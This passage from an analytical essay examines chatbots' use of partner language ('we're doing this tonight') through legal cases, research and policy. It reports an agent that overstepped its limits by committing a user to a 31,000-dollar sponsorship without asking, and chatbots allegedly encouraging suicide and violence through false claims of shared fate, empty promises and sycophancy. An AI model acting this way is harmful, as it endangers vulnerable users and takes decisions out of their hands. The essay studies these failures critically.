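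The woman who follows a chat model's advice to resign belongs in the third row. If the model confidently but wrongly told her that she had no notice period, Yao would ask whether it had shown any uncertainty or given a source she could check. If it hadn't, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. "We're doing this tonight" is harder to classify. It is also false, but the harm comes from how it pushes her to resign, and a label saying "check important facts" wouldn't prevent that.

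### The sponsorship in Davos

Yao's best example of an agent choosing the means comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

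Yao doesn't count this as drift. Buying a sponsorship is an expensive way to get into Davos, but the agent was still pursuing Heyneman's goal. Their plans didn't fit together, though. Heyneman planned to be at Davos, presumably without spending $31,000 on it, and the agent filled in the rest of the plan without asking him.

In Bratman's account, partners are committed to helping each other do their parts, a feature that Yao leaves out. Heyneman's part was going to be paying, so a partner with this commitment would have asked whether he could afford it.

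Someone who hires a contractor to fix a roof and leaves the method to him isn't generally liable for the contractor's carelessness. Yao argues that, by the same reasoning, a general request for meetings shouldn't make Heyneman responsible for the agent's five-figure commitment. Responsibility may fall on the developer, the company that deployed the agent or the supplier of its tools, if they let the agent agree to payments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts, he would share the fault.

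The comparison is weak in one respect, because a roofer can pay for the damage he causes and an agent has no money. Yao therefore makes whoever equipped the agent pay. That may be fair, but it treats the developer more like the firm that supplied an unsafe ladder than like the roofer. Yao's approach also leaves out the businessman, who may have turned down another sponsor. Under contract law, whether he could hold Heyneman to the deal would probably depend on whether he had good reason to think Heyneman had authorized it.

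Yao proposes that before an agent does anything irreversible, legally significant or costly, or anything that affects other people, it should describe the act and wait for approval. He admits that users may habitually approve requests without reading them. Even so, a message at two in the morning saying "They want 24,000 francs. Shall I agree?" would have left the decision with Heyneman. Because the agent sent no such message, it was false to say "we agreed to sponsor the event", although "we asked for a speaking slot" was a fair description of what they had done.

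## Partner language before suicide and violence

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on October 2, 2025, after about two months of conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini. In March 2026 his father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The complaint attributes messages to Gemini that include a joint mission, a promise and a claim to share Jonathan's fate. Joel's lawyers chose which messages to quote, and Google disputes their description of the conversations, so the account of what Gemini wrote remains an allegation.

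### Gavalas v. Google

According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, which summarizes the complaint, the chatbot started calling itself Xia, claimed to be conscious and called itself Gavalas's wife after he upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025. The complaint, which Wallman reprinted in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*, alleges that the chatbot also convinced him that "he had been chosen to lead a war" to free it from captivity.

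In one of the war's missions, according to TIME, Gemini claimed that it and Gavalas were acting together against Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. On September 29 Gavalas drove to a logistics hub near Miami airport, allegedly on Gemini's instructions, prepared to destroy a truck and kill any witnesses. The truck never came, and he went home. After a series of failed missions, Gemini allegedly began encouraging him to die. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes his father's complaint, which calls this a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide".

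The missions were worded as shared plans. If the complaint is accurate, Gemini supplied much of the plan, so "we planned this" would be a loosely fair description. But Gavalas went to the airport alone, and only he and other people were in danger. The missing truck should also have counted as evidence against the whole story. In Levesque and colleagues' theory of teamwork, a partner who learns that a goal can't be reached has to tell the other. Gemini's only source of information about the truck was Gavalas, and by his father's account the failures led to more instructions.

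According to AI Law Wiki, the chatbot set a countdown on October 1. It described his death as a "transference" that would let him and Gemini be together. CBS News quotes one of its replies to his fear of dying: "You are choosing to arrive." In another reply, quoted by IBTimes UK, Gemini wrote, "It's okay to be scared. We'll be scared together."

A good counsellor could say the first of those two sentences. The second falsely claims a shared fate, because Gavalas's death would not end or endanger Gemini, whether or not models can have feelings. It also presents his fear as something for the two of them to get through on the way to an act that only he would carry out, whereas an advisor, like most friends, would treat fear as a reason to stop. The complaint alleges that Gemini pushed harder each time he expressed fear.

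The promise of reunion was that he would close his eyes and then find the chatbot holding him. In Tang and colleagues' terms, this is an empty promise due to a lack of capability, since no tool could make it possible to keep. Nobody who dies relying on such a promise can find out that it was empty, whereas a woman who oversleeps finds out that her promised reminder never came and won't rely on the next one.

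IBTimes UK also quotes a message in which the chatbot told Gavalas that a "security perimeter" was active around his room. This is a false action claim, because the chatbot had no means of providing such protection.

### Google's reply

Google called the conversations fantasy role-play. In a statement quoted by the Miami Herald, it added that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. Google also conceded that its models are "not perfect". According to the lawsuit, however, Gemini replied "No" when Gavalas asked it directly whether this was a role-playing experience.

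Both sides may be describing real messages. A chatbot can give a hotline number in one reply and return to the story in the next. The reminders that Gemini was an AI may also have helped less than Google implies. In the story Gavalas believed, his wife was an AI held captive by the company that made her, so those reminders would fit the story. To contradict it, Gemini would have had to write that it wasn't conscious, that there was no war and that nobody would be waiting for him.

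The two sides also disagree about safeguards. Fortune (2026) quotes the lawsuit's claim that "no self-harm detection was triggered", but according to AI Law Wiki, the same complaint also alleges that Gavalas's account had 38 "sensitive query" flags that led to no intervention. Both could be true if one system recorded the flags and nothing acted on them, but only Google's records could confirm that. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it wasn't clear whether the most alarming conversations had ever reached human reviewers, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Google's statement linked to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm, but Gavalas was using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

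The lawsuit alleges negligence and defective design. AI Law Wiki's record of the case ends in April 2026. By then, Google had not filed an answer or a motion, the court had scheduled a first case management conference for June 2, and none of the allegations had been tested in court.

### Two other cases

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Police arrested him before he hurt anyone. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created in the app Replika, and prosecutors read some of them out in court. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied "I'm impressed". When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "That's very wise". When he asked whether it still loved him, it answered "Absolutely I do".

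These replies express approval and love, but none is partner language. They seem to have encouraged Chail without giving Sarai a part in the attack. The closest thing to a shared fate was his own idea that he and Sarai would be together forever if he went through with it. He had also begun planning before he joined Replika in December 2021. Earlier that year he had applied for military and police jobs to get near the royal family. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital, and found that he had acted on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic.

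In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had been talking for months to ChatGPT, which he called Bobby. The Wall Street Journal reported that near the end he wrote about being together with it in another life, and that ChatGPT replied, "With you to the last breath and beyond." The reply combines a claim of shared fate ("to the last breath") with a promise of reunion ("and beyond"), so it closely resembles what Gemini allegedly told Gavalas.

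However, the reply is about Soelberg's own death. His mother's estate, represented by Edelson, the law firm that also represents Joel Gavalas, alleges that ChatGPT led to hers by validating his paranoid delusions, telling him he had "divine cognition" and building a conspiracy theory with his mother at its centre. A chatbot can do all of that without saying "we". Preventing the killing would have required stopping ChatGPT from confirming his beliefs about her, and deleting every "with you" from its replies might have made no difference.

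### What 19 users' chat logs contain

Lawsuits and news stories quote the worst lines, while *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines whole chat histories, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Where the records identified the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT for much of the period.

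The researchers wrote 28 codes for behaviors in messages, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. A Gemini model applied the codes to every message. Two researchers then read each message it had marked as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. The table shows how often each kind of reply appeared within the next three messages. A chatbot could give more than one kind of reply.

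| What the chatbot did | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledged the feelings** | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| **Discouraged harm, or pointed to help** | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| **Encouraged or facilitated harm** | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last figure. Its introduction and one of its charts put encouragement of violence at a third, but a passage in the results puts it at 17%, which looks like a mix-up with the figure for discouraging violence. A larger problem is that the percentages are rough. When the researchers checked ten messages that the Gemini model had marked as facilitating violence, most of the human raters agreed with the label on only three. The result was also three of ten for facilitating self-harm and for discouraging violence. These checks covered messages from anywhere in the logs, and the model may have done better on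 direct replies to a threat.

Only three of the 19 users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so the one-third rate of replies encouraging violence mostly describes a couple of users' conversations. One of these users wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge after that, "do it with her beside you". This offers him a partner for the violence, though the partner is a character and the chatbot doesn't write "we".

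Moore and colleagues also tested whether declarations of attachment went with longer conversations. For each code they fitted this equation to individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × position + error

Here "code" is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if it doesn't, and "position" is how much of the conversation is already over. e^β₁ is the length of the rest of the conversation after a message with the code, divided by its length after a message without it. If β₁ were 0.69, the rest of the conversation would be about twice as long after a message with the code.

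The ratio was more than two for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot. Conversations also tended to last longer after expressions of friendship and after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. But the equation doesn't adjust for differences between users. People who have fallen in love with a chatbot probably declare it more often and stay longer, so the result can't show that the declarations kept them talking. In the three messages after a user's romantic remark, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest itself.

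### Looking for joint action in the codes

None of the 28 codes is specifically for claims that the chatbot and the user are doing something together. The closest code, non-romantic affinity, covers messages that emphasize a "partnership, or ongoing connection". It would apply to a chatbot that calls the user "co-author", but the instructions specifically exclude a bare "we", as in "now we have a chance to explore it further".

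That code is also among the least reliable. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For this code, kappa was 0.028 between the Gemini model and the majority of human raters, and only 0.11 among the humans themselves. The 21,580 chatbot messages that the model marked as friendly affinity therefore can't be used as a count of partner language.

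Promises fall under a broader code for chatbots that misrepresent their abilities. This code covers practical commitments that a chatbot can't plausibly carry out, as well as claims to have a body or to see private data. The model applied it to 83,342 messages, but that total doesn't show how many were empty promises.

The selection of users also limits the study. They came forward, many through a support group, because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Readers can learn from the study what such conversations contain, but not how common they are or how they differ from conversations that end well.

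Researchers can't separate the effect of partner language from other influences in these logs or in the three criminal and civil cases. Sycophancy, including flattery, appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in the logs, and about a fifth implied that the chatbot was sentient. Gavalas allegedly had a romance, a delusion and a story about a war at the same time as the shared-fate claim. The rest might have been enough without "We'll be scared together", but that sentence may also have mattered a great deal, because it came when he was afraid. One quotation in a complaint can't show which is true. Researchers could at least add a code for co-agency claims and compare a user's next message after "we'll do this" with the next message after "you can do this". That would measure partner language directly, but it wouldn't settle the question of cause.

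### When a person says the words

A court has considered how far one person's words can cause another's suicide. Conrad Roy, 18, died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17. They lived in different towns and knew each other mostly through text messages and phone calls. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, and the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019).

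At first Carter used partner language to encourage Roy to stay alive. In June 2014, when she was about to enter a hospital for an eating disorder, she asked him to come too so that they could support each other. He refused. Over the following weeks she began helping him plan his death and complaining when he put it off. When he worried about his family, she promised to look after them, which removed one of his reasons to live.

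She also asked him to promise that he would do it that day. He promised, and then wrote, "I have to now." She told him that he couldn't break a promise. The promise did not bind him legally or morally, and she could have released him from it with a single text. But his reply is a very clear example of the sense of commitment, because he now describes dying as something he has to do after telling her he would, rather than something he wants.

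The trial judge found that Carter's conduct before the last phone call was reckless but didn't cause Roy's death, because Roy was still acting on his own plans. The call changed the case. Roy broke off the attempt because he was scared, and Carter told him to go back. She then listened and called nobody. There is no recording of the call, so the court relied largely on what she later texted a friend, and on supporting evidence. The trial judge found that Roy had broken the "chain of self-causation" when he stopped. The higher court read this finding to mean that Carter then overpowered Roy's will.

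Carter argued that the conviction punished her for speech. The court answered that it was "not punishing words alone" but reckless words that caused a death. It distinguished her case from general discussions of suicide and from a family's conversations with a terminally ill adult. The principle goes back to at least 1816, when another Massachusetts court tried a prisoner for urging the man in the next cell to kill himself. The jury acquitted him, but the judge had instructed them that advice alone could make someone guilty of homicide.

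The court based its decision on several facts together: Roy was ill and had told Carter of his fears, she knew she had some control over him, he had just stopped, and she instructed him to resume. Her choice of "we" or "you" made no difference. A lawyer could compare this with the claim that Gemini pushed harder whenever Gavalas was afraid, but the comparison doesn't extend to criminal guilt. Carter knew what was happening as she spoke, whereas a model can't stand trial and there may have been nobody at Google reading the conversation. The case is better evidence about people, since a court accepted that someone miles away can use words alone to overcome another person's decision to stop.

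### Commitments to stay alive

Clinicians have tried to use the same pressure to prevent suicide. In a *no-suicide contract*, a patient promises a therapist not to attempt suicide, usually for a set time or until the next appointment. The practice spread from the 1970s onwards, but reviewers have repeatedly found no good evidence that it prevents suicide. Jerome Kroll surveyed psychiatrists in Minnesota and reported in 2000 that 41% of those who used such contracts had had a patient die by suicide or make a serious attempt after agreeing to one. Patients can therefore still be at serious risk after making the promise. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that contracts have no effect, because psychiatrists presumably use them with the patients they worry about most.

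A contract also specifies what patients must not do without giving them anything to do instead. It may discourage honesty too, because a patient who later feels worse has a reason to hide it from the person she made the promise to.

*Safety planning* has better evidence. The patient and a clinician write down the warning signs of a crisis, things the patient can do alone to get through it, people and places that offer distraction, friends or relatives to ask for help, and professionals to contact. The professional contacts include crisis lines such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans (116 123) in Britain and Ireland. They also agree on how to make the patient's surroundings safer.

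In a 2018 study, Barbara Stanley and colleagues compared 1,640 patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. Some departments offered safety planning with follow-up phone calls, and the others gave their usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of patients in the safety planning group and 5.3% in the usual care group had some suicidal behaviour. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the calls may have helped as much as the plan.

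A smaller trial by Craig Bryan and colleagues, published in 2017, did randomly assign 97 American soldiers at risk of suicide to either a contract or a crisis response plan, which is much like a safety plan. Within six months, five of the 32 soldiers with a contract had attempted suicide, compared with three of the 65 with a plan. One or two different outcomes would change that result a lot, but the difference was in the same direction as in the larger study.

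A clinician can accurately say "Let's write this down together" about a safety plan because she contributes to it. In Stanley and colleagues' study, someone from the hospital also phoned afterwards. A chat model can truthfully say something similar about writing the plan, but not about phoning. One chatbot in Moore and colleagues' logs came close to getting this right when it told a user in distress, "I can stay with you right now," and asked the user to hold on a little longer. "Stay" overstates what a program that runs only when someone writes to it can do, but the promise covered the present conversation, and the chatbot could keep replying.

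### Why waiting is different

If a person in crisis agrees with someone to do nothing until morning and the agreement turns out to be a mistake, the result is a bad night. In the morning they can agree to wait again, ask for a different kind of help or drop the arrangement. The person can't correct a mistaken agreement to die that night after acting on it.

A person could feel as much pressure to keep an agreement to wait as to keep an agreement to do something irreversible, but only waiting protects their ability to decide again later. The difference is starker if, as Gilbert holds, neither party can cancel a joint commitment alone. Someone who had agreed to wait until morning would then feel bound for a few hours, while someone who had agreed to die would need another's permission to live. Nobody should accept a theory of commitment that gives such a demand any moral weight.

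The argument depends on people changing their minds, which they often do. About nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt don't later die by suicide. Roy had abandoned each of his earlier attempts or sought rescue, and he was doing so again when Carter told him to go back.

The same reasoning covers violence against others. If a man puts off an attack until tomorrow, he can still change his mind, and the police can stop him if someone has warned them. Waiting isn't always safe, though. Someone who has already hurt themselves needs an ambulance at once, and they could die if a chatbot only asked them to wait with it. Delay makes sense for an act that can't be undone, but not for a call for help, since an apology can make up for an unnecessary call.

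## Whether models should be trained to avoid partner language

A company that wants its chat model to stop telling people "we're doing this tonight" has to decide what is wrong with the sentence. It could train the model to avoid the word "we", to avoid claiming to take part in acts when it doesn't, or to avoid urging people towards acts they can't undo. A model could follow any one of these rules and still break the other two.

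### What companies and lawmakers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version released in October 2026, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, centres on five values. It asks models to be faithful to what people intend, to keep harm to a minimum, to be honest and open, to support human agency and to show care. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules about style. So if partner language breaks the spec, it is more likely to conflict with honesty or human agency than with a rule about wording.

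According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers what a model does as well as what it knows, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. "We're doing this tonight" does badly on honesty because a chat model without email access won't be doing anything tonight, and on agency because it treats the woman's decision as already made. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also say the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August. That section seems to apply clearly to a model that promises a reminder but has no scheduler.

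*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from the spec that is close to the resignation letter, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its own forecast "as a decision the user has already made". This counts against the partner's reply, and equally against a model that quietly delays because it has concluded that the woman will regret the letter in the morning.

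The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gave sending an email as an example of an act that is difficult or impossible to reverse, and asked for extra care. In the new version, users can now explicitly override the principle about controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he adds that it made no practical difference according to a Claude model he consulted. A user who tells an agent to stop checking with her before it sends emails saves time on lunch invitations, but the agent could also send a resignation letter without asking her.

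Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on specific rules. It asks Claude not to create false impressions, including through framing or implication, and lists doing what you say you'll do as one mark of a good professional. It also says that the best time to stop and ask a human is usually just before a potentially destructive action. Under these principles, whether a "we" is acceptable depends on what the user would take it to mean.

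Laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with whether users know they are talking to a machine. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users this when they start talking to the chatbot and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could otherwise take the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users the operator knows are minors. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A chatbot could comply with the disclosure rules and still use partner language, for example by writing "I'm an AI, and we're doing this tonight."

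China's internet regulator came closer to addressing the problem in draft rules it published in December 2025. The draft prohibited false promises that seriously affect what users do, as well as emotional traps that lead users into unreasonable decisions. A promise of reunion after death would be serious enough to count, though a promised reminder that never arrives might be too trivial.

### A test that permits "we can work on this together"

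In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test of how chatbots behave socially. They used a series of increasingly capable models to search 3.2 million real ChatGPT conversations for opening messages that had drawn a bad reply, such as one in which the chatbot claimed to have a body or flattered the user. Removing duplicates left 322 messages, and models rewrote similar material to supply another 647. For each of the 969 messages, they checked only the rules that a reply was likely to break, for a total of 3,147 checks. Twenty-six models answered every message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers.

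One rule in the judge's instructions penalizes "we humans" and "our emotions" because they suggest that the model is a person. It exempts "we can work on this together" and "let's figure this out" as normal language for a shared task. The table shows how the instructions would probably apply to partner language.

| What the model writes | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **"We humans all dread Mondays"** | Violation | Places the model among human beings |
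| **"We can work on this together"** | Allowed | Named in the exemption |
| **"We're doing this tonight"** | Allowed | The same exemption seems to cover it |
| **"I will always be here"** | Violation | Presents the model as permanently available |
| **"We'll be scared together"** | Violation | Claims an emotion |

The exemption makes sense when testing whether a model passes itself off as human, but less sense when judging whether it is honest about its part in an act. If the woman has pasted in her letter, the model can truthfully say "we can work on this together" about the editing. "We're doing this tonight" is false if the model can't send anything, but a judge following these instructions has no reason to treat the two statements differently.

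Grok-4.7, the best model, failed 13.8% of the checks, and Grok-3, released 19 months earlier, failed 67.3%. A company's models can therefore change a great deal in less than two years, although it's impossible to tell from the test what xAI, which makes Grok, did to cause the change. Huang and colleagues chose messages that tend to provoke violations, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary use. Pronoun use varied less between models than any other behaviour, with 39 percentage points between the best and the worst. When users talked about children, models broke the pronoun rule in 92% of the relevant checks, perhaps because "we all lose our temper with our kids" is a natural way to comfort a parent.

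Huang and colleagues regard the behaviours as precursors of harm, based on court cases, research on how people become attached to each other, and what psychologists told them. They don't claim that any single violation harms a user. An informed adult can override most of the rules, for instance by asking for role-play.

### Four policies

A company could leave partner language alone, ban every co-agency claim, allow only true ones, or restrict such claims more tightly the harder an act is to undo. The table applies each policy to the three replies the woman might get at ten in the evening.

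| | **Advisor:** "You lose nothing by waiting until morning" | **Partner without tools:** "We're doing this tonight. I'm with you" | **Agent:** "I'll send it if you tell me to, but I can't get it back afterwards" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave it alone** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Ban all co-agency claims** | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked, because the agent commits itself to a part |
| **Allow only true claims** | Allowed | Blocked, because the model has no part in sending | Allowed |
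| **Restrict by reversibility** | Allowed | Blocked for a resignation, though perhaps not for a draft | Allowed, if the policy restricts urging and not information |

The ban does the most damage to the agent's reply, the most useful of the three. Under the ban, the agent could say only that the letter is in her drafts folder. She might reasonably conclude that she has to send it herself, then write "OK, go" without meaning it as an instruction and find that the agent has sent the letter.

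A rule that allows only true claims gets all three replies right but misses some others. Suppose the agent writes, "We've got the letter ready. Let's send it now." The first sentence may well be true, and the second is a proposal, so it can't be true or false. An agent with access to her email could make that proposal sincerely, but it would still push her towards something she can't take back.

Restricting claims by how reversible their consequences are would rule out that sentence. On its own, though, this policy would allow small falsehoods wherever the stakes seem low. A chat model that can't send reminders could still promise to remind her about a dentist's appointment, because she could book another, and she would miss the first one.

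The best policy seems to combine these two. A model should never claim a part it doesn't have, and it should urge the user less as the act gets harder to undo. It should also tell her *more* about its own part as the stakes rise. With an agent, the evening might go like this:

- **Editing the draft:** "Let's cut the second paragraph, it sounds bitter." She can put the paragraph back.
- **Sending a copy to herself:** "I can email this to you so you can read it on your phone." Nobody else will see it.
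- **Sending it to her manager:** "I'll send it if you tell me to, but I can't get it back afterwards." The agent explains its part and leaves the decision to her.

A chat model without tools could also use the first of these lines, because it is helping to edit. At the last step, it could say only that she would send the letter herself.

### The arguments for restriction

A false "we" misinforms the woman about who will act. One reply is that nobody takes such language literally. *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* (Cooperman, 2026) describes ChatGPT making a similar point to a journalist who thinks chatbots should stop saying "I". ChatGPT answered that nobody thinks a GPS is claiming to be conscious when it says "I have recalculated the route".

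That is a good answer about consciousness, but the GPS really has recalculated the route, so a driver can rely on the message without believing anything strange about the device. The woman can't rely on "We're doing this tonight" in the same way if the model can't send an email. She can know that she is talking to a program and still be wrong about what it will do.

Cooperman also objected when ChatGPT told her that "we allow chatbots to say 'I'", because it had counted itself among the people who allow this. This is the kind of "we" that EUDAIMONIA penalizes. It is also false, but it is a much smaller problem for someone who needs help at eleven at night, because it doesn't suggest that anyone is about to help them.

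A second argument for restricting partner language is that it may put pressure on people. Someone who feels that a partner is counting on her may go through with a plan she has begun to doubt. The evidence for this is weak when people know that the partner is a program, but that objection would be stronger if the restriction took away something valuable. Near an irreversible act, she loses only some urging from a model that will bear none of the consequences.

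The third argument is that she can't correct a mistake afterwards. But waiting can also do harm that can't be undone. A job offer may expire at midnight, or someone may have a single evening to leave a violent partner while he is out. A rule that treats every delay as safe would fail these people. The comparison has to be between what they would lose by acting and what they would lose by waiting. In the second example, a model should help the person leave.

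### The arguments against

Partner language may help people do things they want to do, as the idea of working together did in Carr and Walton's puzzle experiments. If "let's do ten more minutes" gets a student through her revision, a total ban would deprive her of that help. A policy based on truth and reversibility would keep most of the benefit. It would allow this sentence if the model is setting the questions, because the model can then say it truthfully and a wasted ten minutes does her no lasting harm.

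A model can be warm without saying "we." "That sounds like an awful week" is kind and doesn't claim that the model is taking part in anything. Removing "we" wouldn't stop people from growing fond of chatbots, so a company worried about attachment would have to look at much more than pronouns. Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that even users who are certain an AI isn't conscious can become deeply attached to it.

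Another complaint is that careful wording sounds clumsy. ChatGPT gave Cooperman the example of "This language model cannot answer that" in place of "I don't know". She replied that a chatbot could leave itself out and write "Could you please rephrase that", which works well in that case. Avoiding false claims of co-agency is easier still, because it requires no unusual grammar. A chatbot can replace "we could send it tomorrow, together" with the shorter "you could send it tomorrow".

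The most serious objection to a total ban is that it could lead agents to misdescribe their own actions. An agent that sends an email and then writes as though the user sent it alone misleads her and makes mistakes harder to trace. If the email went to the wrong address, she needs to know whether she or the agent entered the address. Defenders of a total ban have no good reply to this. The objection doesn't apply to a rule that requires the language to be true, under which the agent should write "I sent it to the address in your contacts."

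### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why reversibility matters so much. Let p be the chance that the act is a mistake, B the benefit if it is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and r the share of that loss the person can recover. Encouraging the act pays, on average, when

(1 − p)B > p(1 − r)L

The left side is the expected benefit, and the right side is the expected loss that can't be recovered. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that resigning has a 10% chance of being a mistake (p = 0.1), gains 10 if it is right, and loses 100 if it is wrong.

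| Share of the loss she can recover | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Does encouragement pay? | Highest chance of a mistake at which it would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 9 | 0.5 | Yes | 67% |
| **50%** | 9 | 5 | Yes | 17% |
| **None** | 9 | 10 | No | 9% |

The last column is B / (B + (1 − r)L), which comes from solving the inequality for p. A model could encourage her even when the act is probably a mistake if she can recover nearly everything, but it needs to be more than 90% sure she is right if she can recover nothing.

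The formula doesn't include the strength of the encouragement. If encouragement changes what only one woman in fifty does, the expected benefit and the expected loss both fall to a fiftieth, and the larger one is still larger. So the weak evidence about pressure is a reason to expect small effects per conversation, but it doesn't show that those effects are good.

However, the value of p in the formula depends on which women are counted. Many who ask for help with a resignation letter would send it whatever the model said. The encouragement makes a difference only to those who were hesitating, some of them for good reasons. The chance of a mistake is probably higher among those who hesitate than among everyone who asks.

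The formula also compares acting only with never acting, whereas the woman can usually wait until morning. If the chance of a mistake is only 5%, the expected gain from encouragement exceeds the expected loss even when she can recover nothing (9.5 against 5). But if she would notice half of all such mistakes after a night's sleep, and wouldn't be put off a good decision, waiting saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5. The model should then suggest sleeping on it, unless she would lose more than that by waiting, which is about a quarter of what she stands to gain. If she could recover 95% of the loss, waiting would save only 0.125, and the model would have little reason to suggest it.

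Nobody should use this calculation to decide how a model responds to a suicidal person, because for some values of p and B it would imply that the model ought to encourage that person to die. The model should instead follow a fixed rule never to encourage suicide and to help the person reach other people.

### Who decides what the numbers are

A model is in a poor position to estimate p. It has only her side of the story, told after a bad day, and may have no information about her savings or her manager. She knows much more, but she may be less objective than usual at ten in the evening.

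It can estimate r more accurately. An agent can look up her notice period and check whether the email service can recall a message. But people disagree about how easily actions can be undone, as Sufi's ratings of tools showed, so a model can probably manage only rough classes such as "easy to undo", "needs somebody else's agreement" and "permanent". When it isn't sure, it can ask her whether her employer has ever let anyone withdraw a resignation.

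B and L depend on what she cares about. Losing the job might mean living cheaply for a few months, or losing the health insurance that pays for a child's treatment. A company that fixed these values for everyone would be deciding how millions of people should weigh security against happiness. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a similar worry about obedience. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

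Restricting partner language is milder than refusing instructions. The woman can still send her letter, and an agent will still send it if she tells it to. The only difference is that the agent won't urge her to send it.

She might reasonably want the urging, though. Suppose she writes, "I've thought about this for six months and I've decided. I just need a push." Another list of considerations would be patronizing. The model could write, "You've thought about this for six months, and the letter is clear and polite. You can send it whenever you're ready." This encourages her, is true if her account is, and leaves the decision with her, which "we're doing this" does not. Her request is a good reason for the model to change its tone, but it doesn't change the facts, so an agent should still mention that it can't get the letter back after sending it.

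### Writing the rule down

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to give it written instructions with every conversation. Miller (2026) used this method in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* to remove a model's first-person voice. He wrote seven rules for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The first banned "I", "we", "my", "our" and "let's". Others banned expressions of emotion, hedging, chatty phrasing, greetings, and phrases such as "as mentioned earlier" that suggest a lasting observer.

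Miller gave the model 30 programming tasks, each followed by a short reply such as "OK" or "What about edge cases?" He ran each task 13 times with the rules and 13 times without any instructions, for a total of 780 conversations. A program counted phrases that matched a list of humanlike expressions.

| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **All humanlike expressions** | 1,233 | 33 |
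| **First-person words** | 735 | 1 |
| **Average length of the model's replies, per conversation** | 528 words | 267 words |

The rules clearly changed the wording. Many of the remaining 33 matches were probably false alarms, because the program couldn't distinguish a hedge about the model's own opinion from an ordinary statement that some code "could be shorter". A program that searched for "we" to find partner language would have the same problem, because it would flag "we wrote this" whether or not the model had helped write it.

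Miller didn't measure whether the shorter replies were as good, or whether people checked the model's work more carefully. He argues that "I've fixed the bug" implies that somebody has verified the fix, whereas "Applied patch to line 42" prompts the reader to check. That seems right, but his rules also replace "I verified that the test passes" with "The test passes", so a programmer can no longer tell whether the model ran the test or is only predicting the result. For an agent that handles someone's email, the first person is often the simplest way to say who did what.

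The experiment also involved no training. The model behaved differently only when it was given the rules, and it would return to its old way of speaking if a developer left them out. The tasks were about code, too, so the experiment did not cover conversations in which someone needs comforting.

A written rule on partner language should include a difficult example, such as one in which an agent can truthfully say "we" but is strongly tempted to hurry the user along. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

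### Training on people's preferences

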